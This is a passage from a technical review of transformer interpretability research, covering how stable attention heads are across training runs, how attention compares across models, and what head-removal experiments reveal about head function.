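Depth was less consistent. In the 14M model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. In the earlier study by Rivière and Trott, heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word before it were split between the same two layers, which adds to the suspicion that many of them were ordinary previous-token heads. Across the four sizes, average attention to the previous token fell with depth, while the strongest individual heads tended to be near the middle. When Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, the timing results held but these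 depth results did not.

Larger models developed the pattern slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. Part of the higher peak could be a selection effect, since the best of 384 heads in the 410M model is likely to score higher by chance than the best of 24 in the 14M model.

### Matching heads between training runs

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) contains the largest comparison of individual heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations, which varied the number of layers and heads, the presence of feed-forward networks and the training algorithm. They trained each of the 24 smaller configurations 50 times and each of the two 12-layer ones five times.

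Their score starts with the cosine similarity between two heads' attention tables, A and B, for the same prompt:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all entries in the tables. The result is 1 for identical tables and 0 for tables with no attention in common. They average this result over 100 prompts, find the most similar head to each head in the same layer of another run, and average these best matches over all other runs.

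For example, suppose a layer has three heads. A head in run 1 has average similarities of 0.42, 0.91 and 0.60 with the three heads in run 2, and 0.55, 0.38 and 0.73 with those in run 3. Its highest similarity is 0.91 in run 2 and 0.73 in run 3, so its stability score is the mean of these, 0.82.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the top. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way up.

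Bali and colleagues also searched all layers for each head's closest match. Scores rose slightly because there were more candidates, but most matches still came from the same depth. Heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often. This is some of the better evidence that similar patterns recur at similar depths, at least between runs of the same design.

The training algorithm made a clear difference. Using AdamW, which adds weight decay, made heads more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward networks. It hardly changed how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query matrices also tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, although it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (With two layers, a correlation can only be 1 or −1, so those eight configurations add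 little.)

Scores fell sharply as prompts got longer. Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths of 5 to 50 words, and attribute the fall to the greater variety of links in longer text. The causal mask accounts for part of the fall because it makes the first row the same in every head's table. A perfect previous-token head and a perfect first-token head also agree on the second row, where the previous token is the first token. Their similarity is therefore 2/n for a prompt of n tokens, or 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50.

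### How attention to the first token affects the score

Two heads can score well because both use the first token as a default. Suppose each gives a weight w to the first token and puts the rest on a single other token, which is never the same for both heads. In a long prompt, their similarity is approximately

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

| Weight on the first token | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 |
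| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 |

Two heads that shared only a sink with a weight of 0.6 would score about as high as the least stable layer in the eight-layer model. Bali and colleagues' published configuration adds a start marker to texts by default, which gives the heads an obvious sink. The models were small and were trained on only 2 to 9 billion tokens, but Gu and colleagues found that sinks can form within that much training.

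Sinks would not easily explain the dip in the middle layers. First-token heads are usually missing from the lowest layers and common further up, so they should raise the middle layers' scores more than layer 1's. If so, the real gap between layer 1 and the middle layers is larger than reported. The recovery in the top layers is more doubtful because shared sinks could cause it.

Attention sinks could also explain the benefit of AdamW. Gu and colleagues found that moderate weight decay increases the share of heads with sinks, so weight decay could raise the stability scores without making the rest of the attention more similar. Deleting the first column of each attention matrix and rescaling the rows before comparing them would test these possibilities.

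Layer 1 may score well because its heads attend broadly, and evenly spread attention looks the same in any model. An untrained model would be a useful baseline because its attention is nearly even and would give almost perfect matches.

The score also does not establish one-to-one matches, because several heads can be matched to the same partner. Bali and colleagues compared heads within each layer and found that they were most alike near the bottom and top of the network and most distinct in the middle. A head in layer 1 may therefore have several equally good matches in another run, while only one particular head would be a good match for a middle-layer head. High scores in the outer layers are better evidence that the same kinds of head recur than that the same individual heads do.

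When Bali and colleagues removed heads one at a time, they found that in deeper layers the less stable heads tended to matter more than the more stable ones, though the correlations were small and noisy. They also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it. However, they scored the residual stream with a different similarity measure that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

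### One task in six training runs

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories, changing only the random seed. Some of the training texts stated a secret code and later asked for it, and all six models learned to answer. To find the heads responsible, Xu looked for those whose output at the question became much more varied during training. The model has eight layers of 16 heads, and the table numbers both from zero.

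| Seed | Selected heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0-3, 0-6, 0-14, 0-15 |
| 271 | 6-1, 6-10, 7-9, 7-15 |
| 149 | 6-2, 6-5, 6-6, 6-7, 7-13 |
| 256 | 5-10, 6-2, 6-4, 7-6, 7-13 |
| 123 | 5-5, 6-5, 6-11, 7-2, 7-4, 7-13 |
| 314 | 5-7, 5-14, 5-15, 7-0, 7-5 |

One run relies on the first layer, while in the other five the selected heads are in the last three layers. In the run with seed 42, the four selected heads each gave the code between 0.14 and 0.27 of their attention when the model had to answer, and no other head in that layer gave it more than 0.06. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the same model, removing the heads selected for seed 271 had almost no effect.

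The reverse test gave a different result. In the model with seed 271, removing its own selected heads lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%, but removing heads 0-3, 0-6, 0-14 and 0-15 lowered it to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these four first-layer heads. But head numbers are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same four to matter in an independent run. Perhaps the first layer as a whole matters in that model, and removing almost any four of its heads would have done similar damage. The random heads that Xu removed for comparison came only from the last two layers, so the experiment does not rule this out.

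This is good evidence that a learned ability does not have a fixed depth, but it comes from an artificial task in a small model. Xu had only one run of each larger model, so could not repeat the comparison on them.

Changing the training text late in a run has much less effect than starting a new run. Xu continued training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model on a second collection of English web pages. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after, and the share of first-token heads stayed at 20.1%. The second collection was similar to the first and the extra training was short, so switching to code or another language might have changed more.

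### The mix of head types

Models of different sizes have the same kinds of head in different proportions. Xu ranked the heads of three models by how varied their outputs were over training and labelled the top 21% by their main pattern:

| Main pattern | GPT-2-style, 124M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| Current token | 47% | 37% | 23% |
| First token | 0% | 20% | 25% |
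| Induction | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| No clear pattern | 7% | 7% | 19% |

(The published counts for the 410M model fall one short of the total.)

The two smaller models differ in training text, position encoding and training code, and slightly in size. Xu suggests the training text may explain why Pythia has more first-token heads, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences. The two Pythia models share the same training text, so the differences between them have more to do with size.

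The number of induction heads falls partly because each head gets only one label. When Xu checked every head for induction, whatever its main pattern, 11 heads in Pythia 410M passed the threshold, compared with about six in the 124M model. The Pythia heads were less selective, with a maximum of 203 compared with 681, and most ranked outside the top 30. The number does not simply grow with model size, since only three or four heads passed in each of the three models with about a billion active parameters.

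Xu also reports that 17% to 19% of heads have an identifiable specialised function, whatever the size of the model. This figure mostly follows from the method. Xu labelled only the top-ranked 21% of heads, so the result could not exceed 21%, and it came close because most of those heads fit one of the patterns. When Xu classified every head in the models with about a billion active parameters, first-token heads alone made up 54% to 78% of them.

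### Agreement after averaging over heads

Models may agree on where attention goes overall even if they divide the work differently among their heads. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, compared 12 models, six of them autoregressive and six bidirectional. They described a layer by its average attention table A plus the identity matrix I, which stands for the information that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. For a model with two layers, multiplying these gives

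(A₂ + I)(A₁ + I) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂A₁

The terms separate information by whether it moves between tokens zero, one or two times. For a deeper model, the first-order table is the average of the tables for all layers, and the second-order table covers every route through two attention layers.

They then tested whether these tables identify a text. They took a first-order table from one model and, treating the tables as images, searched another model's tables for the most similar one. Among Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3.2-3B, the best match came from the same text between 83% and 96% of the time. The rate was about 92% between BERT and Electra, but only 52% to 76% for pairs that included RoBERTa. This may be partly because BERT and Electra share a tokenizer that RoBERTa does not use, although the autoregressive models matched well despite having different tokenizers.

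Attention sinks cannot easily produce this result, because they make the tables of all texts look alike and the right one harder to pick out. The similarity also disappeared when Liang and colleagues disturbed the models' trained parameters.

A separate network trained to parse sentences from the first-order tables alone chose the right governor for more than 80% of words in the bidirectional models and 62% to 64% in the autoregressive ones. The averaged tables therefore retain a good deal of grammatical information, although the network was trained on correct parses and could have learned some of the grammar from them.

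### Attention by token and by head in 67 models

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to 67 autoregressive models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. They started with the weighted vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed and averaged them over all the tokens that attend. For head h and token j in a text of n tokens,

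mⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ = (1/n) Σᵢ αᵢⱼ⁽ʰ⁾ ‖WO⁽ʰ⁾ vⱼ⁽ʰ⁾‖

Adding this up over heads gives each token's share of the model's attention. Adding it up over tokens gives each head's share. Two invented models show how the first can agree when the second does not:

| | dog | chased | cat | Head's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, head 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Model A, head 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
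| Model B, head 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Model B, head 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In both models, "dog" receives 0.50, "chased" 0.30 and "cat" 0.20, but model B does most of the work with one head.

To compare tokens across models with different tokenizers, Maiorca and colleagues assigned each token's value to its characters, removed the average effect of position and calculated a rank correlation. On 850 documents, a model's token profile had an average correlation of 0.87 with the average profile of the other 66 models. When they used the average profile for a different document, the correlation fell to 0.02. The agreement therefore depends on the text, and a tendency common to all models, such as attending to the first token, cannot explain it. Deleting punctuation raised the correlation slightly, so punctuation does not explain the agreement either.

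The figure of 0.87 somewhat overstates the similarity between unrelated models. Averaging 66 profiles removes each model's quirks, and some of those models are closely related to the one being tested. The average correlation between individual pairs of models was 0.76.

Heads in different models have no natural order, so Maiorca and colleagues grouped them into ten bands by depth and compared how much attention each band contributed. These profiles had a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents within one model, and an average of 0.37 between models with different architectures. The table shows how agreement depends on what two models have in common, though the groups for its two columns are not identical.

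| Pair of models | Tokens | Heads, by depth |
|---|---|---|
| A model and a version trained from it | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same family | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Same architecture, different lab or family | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Different lab and data (tokens) or architecture (heads) | 0.76 | 0.37 |

The 0.37 means that models with different architectures share only a weak tendency to do more of their attention work at certain depths. It does not show whether a given head in one model has a counterpart in another. The 0.99 is easier to reach than the 0.87 because it is based on comparing only ten numbers, and both halves come from the same model. A stricter test, which compared individual heads in one document with their averages over the other 169 documents, still gave 0.95.

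Grammar and word frequency explain only part of the agreement on tokens. A model given each word's position, form, frequency, predictability and grammatical role predicted the shared profile with a correlation of only 0.52. Grammatical role was the best single predictor. Some of the agreement comes from the tokens themselves rather than their context, since Pythia models and others with the same tokenizer still had a correlation of 0.60 on random tokens, compared with 0.83 on real text.

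### Why similar predictions lead to similar attention

Maiorca and colleagues explain the agreement on tokens through influence, which is how much a model's predictions change when one input token's vector changes slightly. If two models give nearly the same predictions before and after any small change to a token, that token must have nearly the same influence in both models.

A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose the two models' scores never differ by more than δ, and the slope of each changes by at most M per unit of input. Estimating the slopes by moving the input a distance r gives

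difference between the slopes ≤ 2δ/r + Mr

The first term allows for a difference of δ at each end of the move, and the second allows for curvature along the way. With δ = 0.01, r = 0.5 and M = 0.04, the slopes can differ by at most 0.06. For full models, Maiorca and colleagues prove a similar result about each token's share of the total influence. Their proof also requires that every prediction depend on the most recent token and that the influence of earlier tokens fade with distance.

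The remaining step is from influence to attention. In a single layer with fixed attention weights, changing token j by a small amount Δ changes a head's output at token i by

αᵢⱼ WO WV Δ

A token that receives more attention, or whose information the head passes on more strongly, therefore has more influence. This holds only approximately in a full model, because the change also passes through later layers and alters the attention weights. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation between a token's attention and its influence was 0.64. The proof covers only influence, so the evidence for its link to attention comes from measurements like this one.

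Other results fit the explanation. Among 26 pairs of models with a shared tokenizer, those with more similar predictions agreed more closely on influence. They also agreed more closely on attention, but only when compared with other pairs that used the same tokenizer. Pythia 410M's agreement with other models stayed near zero until the model predicted text better than is possible from counts of token pairs alone, and reached 0.84 by the end of training.

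In four Mamba models, which have no attention heads and carry information forward in a running state, each token's influence had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the transformers' shared attention profile, compared with 0.50 for the transformer Qwen2.5-0.5B. The shared profile therefore seems to reflect which tokens are useful for prediction, which depends largely on the text. Because the profile adds up attention from all heads, transformers can have similar profiles even when their individual heads behave very differently.

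## Whether an attention pattern shows what a head does

Two models can attend to the same tokens but use the information from them differently. Attention weights, even when adjusted for the length of the value vectors, do not show what information a head moves or whether later layers use it. To learn what a head does for the model, researchers usually have to change its weights or remove it.

### Attention as an explanation of predictions

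The debate began with text classifiers older than BERT. Many had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, and researchers often presented the words with the most attention as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on film reviews, news, medical records and question answering. Most of their networks processed the text in both directions, so the vector at each word could carry information from the whole text.

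Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction was to the word, and how much the prediction changed when they deleted it. On IMDb film reviews, attention and sensitivity had an average rank correlation of 0.37. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the mismatch by mixing information from different words before the attention layer. The same problem arises in the later layers of a transformer.

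They then changed the attention weights by hand and left the rest of the model alone. In one negative review, the original weights were highest for the word "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. For many other texts, they found weights that differed almost as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. Records of patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words determine the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

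Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each text separately, without showing that any one model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to copy the original predictions while attending elsewhere:

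loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

A larger λ pushes the attention further from the original. On four datasets, some of the resulting models classified about as well as the originals, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.40 to 0.51 between the two sets of attention weights (the maximum is 0.69). Very different attention can therefore support the same predictions across a whole dataset, although this is harder to achieve than it appeared from the hand-made weights.

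To test whether the original weights contained useful information, the researchers gave them to a small network that processes each word separately. The table shows the network's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
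| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, so they pick out informative words. But this does not show that the original model relied on those words. On IMDb, the model trained to attend elsewhere scored 0.905, as good as the original, although its weights made the small network perform worse. Its recurrent layers must have carried the information to the positions it attended to, and the original model could have done the same.

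Attention also mattered little for some of these tasks. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the full model to attend equally to every word, its score on one news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They conclude that attention can be a plausible explanation of a prediction but not necessarily the only one, and that anyone who wants the one true explanation should be cautious.

### Different weights with the same output

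In transformers, a head can produce exactly the same output from different weights. Suppose each word's value is a single number:

| | Value | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| chased | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| cat | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Output | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second set looks like a verb head and the first does not, but the rest of the model cannot tell them apart. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this happens whenever a text is long enough. If the value vectors have d numbers and the text has n tokens, there are at least

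n − d − 1

independent ways to change a row of weights without changing the output. BERT's heads have d = 64, so a 128-token passage allows at least 63. In texts of up to 64 tokens, the weights are normally unique, so the result hardly affects tests of grammar on single sentences.

A sharp attention pattern usually cannot change much without changing the head's output, because attention weights cannot be negative. A head that gives a weight of 0.99 to the previous token could move much of that weight and keep the same output only if the other tokens' value vectors averaged to nearly the same vector as the previous token's.

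Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. When they did this on Wikipedia passages like those Clark and colleagues had used, BERT's heavy attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared. This supports the view that attending to a separator is a way for a head to do nothing. But the remaining "effective" weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction to avoid this problem.

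*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof leaves out how a head produces its weights. With the keys fixed, a BERT head can vary only the 64 numbers in its query, so it cannot produce most of the alternative rows. The proof therefore limits what can be inferred from a head's output, but it does not show that the attention table is arbitrary.

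Clark and colleagues answered Jain and Wallace differently. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it made a particular prediction, so they consider a head that links objects to verbs an important finding even if BERT does not always use that head in a later task. This fairly defends the claim that the attention weights contain the information. It does not show whether the model needs that information, which researchers first tried to find out by removing heads.

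### Removing heads from translation models

Voita and colleagues let a translation model learn which heads it could do without. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, which could close completely, and added a charge for every gate that stayed open:

loss = translation loss + λ × Σₕ P(gate h is open)

They started from a trained model, froze the decoder, which produces the translation, and continued to train the encoder with this loss. Raising λ closed more gates. In the English-to-Russian model trained on news and similar text, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. In the subtitle model, they removed 44 and lost 0.25 BLEU.

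Heads with recognised roles tended to survive pruning. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still covered every positional, syntactic and rare-word role that Voita and colleagues had identified. This is good evidence that the roles are useful for translation, but weaker evidence about individual heads, because the encoder kept learning as heads were removed. Some positional heads began to track grammatical relations too, so a surviving head's function could differ from its original one.

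The discarded heads may also have been useful during training. Voita and colleagues pruned heads from all three kinds of attention in the news model, leaving 36 of 144. The pruned model scored 29.06 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A new model trained from scratch with the same 36 heads scored 28.56.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed each of the 96 encoder heads in an English-to-French model, one at a time and without further training. Only eight removals had a statistically significant effect, and four of those improved the translations. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU, from a score of 36.05.

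To remove many heads together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how strongly the loss L responds to a switch ξₕ on each head's output:

importance of head h = average of |∂L/∂ξₕ|

They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, starting with the least important, without a noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. When they kept only 20% of the encoder's heads, BLEU dropped to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept a similar share, 21%, and lost almost nothing. The models and languages differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Voita and colleagues trained their model further, which lets the remaining heads take over.

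Clark and colleagues read these two studies as a sign that there is little to explain about some heads. That may be true, but Michel and colleagues make the more careful claim that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model. If two heads do the same work, removing either one changes nothing, even if that work is essential. BLEU is also a coarse measure, so a head that matters only for an unusual construction would hardly affect the score.

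Some layers need several heads. In the last layer where the French output attends to the English input, keeping only the best of the 16 heads lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

### The indirect-object task in three models

Tests on a narrow task can show more about what a head does than an overall translation score. In the best-known example, a model has to complete the sentence about Mary and John, from the discussion of repeated words, with the indirect object, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses several kinds of head to do this. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Subject-inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from "John", and name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

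Xu tested whether the same attention patterns matter in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. For each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most to the correct name relative to the other name, and five that attended strongly to the subject's name. Xu then replaced each group's output with its average over all prompts. For comparison, Xu removed five random heads from the same layers, repeating this for ten random draws. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation for the random heads in brackets.

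| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Attend to the correct name | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Attend to the subject's name | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Removing the heads that attend to the correct name helped Pythia and hurt OLMo and OLMoE. But in Pythia and OLMo, the effect was about one standard deviation from the average effect of removing random heads, so it could be noise. In OLMoE, it was more than three standard deviations away.

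One of the five heads removed from Pythia, 13-1 (counting from zero), attended about 20 times as much to the correct name as to the other one. This was by far the sharpest preference in any of the three models, yet removing all five heads did no harm.

The models differ most clearly in how much they rely on previous-token heads. Pythia lost almost all of its ability to do the task when these heads were removed, but the other models did not need them. Removing the heads did not change Pythia's accuracy on a task about years, so they are not essential to everything it does.

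Accuracy is a poor measure of whether OLMoE ranks the right name above the wrong one. The model scored "Mary" above "John" on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% its top prediction was not a name. Removing a group of heads can therefore change accuracy just by making all names more or less likely. That might explain why removing OLMoE's previous-token heads raised its accuracy by 26 points.

The difference between the two names' logits measures the model's preference more directly than accuracy does. Removing the heads that attend to the subject's name hardly changed OLMoE's accuracy, but it reduced this difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The odds favoring the right name fell from about 52 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, so these heads clearly affect the choice.

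Xu also states that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 gets only 13% of the prompts right. This seems to contradict Kevin Wang and colleagues, but the model is probably not the GPT-2 small in which they found the circuit. Xu's earlier paper lists its model of that size as trained on a different collection of web text.

### Twelve combinations of task and model

Xu repeated the experiment on three more tasks. In the first, the model must complete a sentence such as "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the second, it must continue a sequence of five days, months, ordinals or numbers. In the third, described earlier, it must name the city where a person lives. For each combination, the table shows the group of heads that Xu identifies as the main cause and the change in accuracy when Xu removed that group.

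| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, −82 | Attend to subject, −32 | Attend to correct name, −18 |
| Later year | Attend to first year, −69 | Attend to first year, −1 | Previous-token, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Attend to last item, −38 | Attend to last item, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Person's city | Attend to correct city, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

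(OLMo's entry for years is there because the logit difference fell by 2.0, not because of the change in accuracy. Pythia's entry for cities leaves out heads that mainly attend to the first token, for reasons explained below.)

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations share the same main cause at a comparable strength. The last row is hard to reconcile with this. OLMo started at 79.0% on the city task and OLMoE at 91.0%, and both lost about 41% of that accuracy without their previous-token heads. Some other contrasts are also weak. On the year task, OLMoE lost 6.0 points without its eight previous-token heads and 4.6 without the five that attend to the first year, a small difference given the unequal numbers of heads.

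There is strong evidence that the same attention pattern can matter a great deal in one model and very little in another. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all scored 99.6% before any heads were removed. Removing the five heads that attend most to the first year lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Removing heads chosen by the same rule lowered OLMo's score by 1 point and OLMoE's by 5.

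Each model comes from a single training run, so the differences between the models could be due to chance as well as to architecture or training data, especially since Xu's six runs of a smaller model relied on different heads for the same task.

Xu offers one architectural explanation, suggesting that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their feed-forward networks, build many abilities on previous-token heads. In OLMoE, the only such model in the study, these heads lead on three of four tasks. The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on a single model and the lead on the year task is so small.

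### What can go wrong when removing heads

Removing a head can understate its importance if another head compensates. GPT-2 small has backup name movers, which take over when researchers remove the main ones. Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B. Removing its name-attending heads raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing its subject-attending heads lowered it by 33. If the effects added up, removing both groups would have lowered accuracy by 26 points. Instead, accuracy fell by 53 points, and the model then scored the wrong name higher on average. The name-attending heads may therefore matter mainly when the other group is missing, although some of the extra drop could come from removing ten heads instead of five.

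Removing heads can also overstate their importance, particularly in the first layer, because many later computations depend on that layer's output. OLMo's score on the sequence task fell 81 points when Xu removed the five heads that attended most to the last item, all of them in the first layer. Removing five random heads from that layer lowered the score by 57.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 18.1. Most of the drop would therefore have happened whichever first-layer heads Xu removed.

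Results for random heads vary so much that a comparison with a single random group can be badly misleading. In Pythia, removing random heads changed accuracy on the sequence task by between −73 and +1 points. Removing the chosen heads changed it by −38, well inside that range. Xu first compared OLMo's subject-attending heads with one random group, whose removal improved accuracy by 5 points, and described the contrast as infinite. Removing random groups lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average across ten groups, so removing the chosen heads was about five times as damaging.

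Even this kind of ratio is unreliable when the random effect is close to zero. Xu reports that OLMoE's name-attending heads have 34 times the effect of random ones, but that ratio is large mainly because the random heads averaged only −0.5. The distance in standard deviations, about 3.4, is a better measure.

### Heads that many tasks depend on

Another check is to remove the same heads and test the model on unrelated tasks. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this with three Llama and three Qwen models. To avoid testing every head separately, they removed many random sets of heads and fitted a simple sum to the results:

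accuracy ≈ baseline + Σ xₕ, summed over the removed heads

Most heads have an effect near zero, so one or two hundred tests were often enough to find the few that matter. The method assumes that the heads' effects are additive, so it could miss heads that compensate for each other.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the five heads that mattered most for mathematics lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 points, but lowered the average on four general tests by only 1.0 point. Two of the heads, 16-21 and 15-13, accounted for most of the loss on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had already found in 2024 that one of these two tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. In this case, the attention patterns and the effect of removal suggest the same function.

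Bair and colleagues also found 12 "universal heads", whose removal damaged several abilities at once. All 12 are in the first two layers, spread across five of the six models. The table gives some examples, with changes in percentage points.

| Model and head | Maths | Code | Swearing and rhyming | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1-29 | −81.3 | −63.4 | +0.3 | −37.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0-31 | −5.8 | −47.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
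| Llama 3.2 3B, 1-23 | −66.1 | −48.7 | −3.8 | −32.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 0-3 | −40.5 | −43.5 | +21.3 | −5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, 0-27 | −19.7 | −44.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 |

"Universal" is a slight exaggeration, since scores for swearing and rhyming did not fall for five of the 12 heads. But the damage is broad, and the errors are unusual. Without head 1-29, Llama often repeated one sentence of its reasoning in maths problems, and it answered every question in one coding test with a function that checks for prime numbers. Researchers who tested this head only on maths might have wrongly concluded that it specialises in maths.

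Removing head 0-31 lowered the score on code by 47 points, even though the head sends nearly all its attention to the start marker, which usually suggests that a head is inactive. The drop may have occurred because Bair and colleagues removed the head by setting its output to zero. A head that always attends to the same marker adds nearly the same vector everywhere, and later layers may have come to depend on that vector. Replacing the output with its average, as Xu did, would keep that constant part. Bair and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear whether the model depends on any part of the head's output that varies with the text.

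### Heads with several roles

A single label can also fail to describe a head that does different things on different texts. The five Pythia heads that are so important for the year task have little in common on general tests. Head 7-0 is an induction head, three others attend mainly to the first token, and one has no clear pattern. On the year task, all five attend from the last token to the first year. Pythia's strongest induction head, 4-4, is not one of the five.

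Classifying a head only by its highest score leaves out any other patterns that also pass the threshold. Xu's general test classifies head 4-1 as a first-token head, with a selectivity of 1,433, but the head also passes the threshold of 30 for attending to the previous token (73), the current token (70) and other nearby tokens (39).

Excluding heads with an unwanted label does not solve the problem. On the city task, four of the five Pythia heads whose removal improved accuracy were first-token heads. When Xu excluded all first-token heads and again chose the five that attended most to the correct city, removing those five lowered accuracy by 16 points, as one would expect of heads that help with the task. In OLMo, removing the five heads chosen this way had almost no effect. Most of OLMo's heads are first-token heads, including the ones that help it with this task.

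Xu's more reliable remedy was to remove the heads one at a time. Of the five heads in OLMo's original group, three helped, one made no difference, and removing the other raised accuracy by 13 points. All five had the same label and attended to the correct city.

A head can combine roles partly because its value vector can hold several kinds of information. With 64 or 128 dimensions, the vector can encode a word's identity in some directions and its grammatical number in others. Different later layers can then use different parts of the head's output.

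Some researchers therefore replace the single label with smaller components, as in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

Heads in current models are not always fully separate. In the Llama and Qwen models that Bair and colleagues studied, heads form groups that share key and value matrices and differ only in their queries. Sometimes several heads that mattered for one ability belonged to the same group, so the ability may depend on information that the whole group shares.
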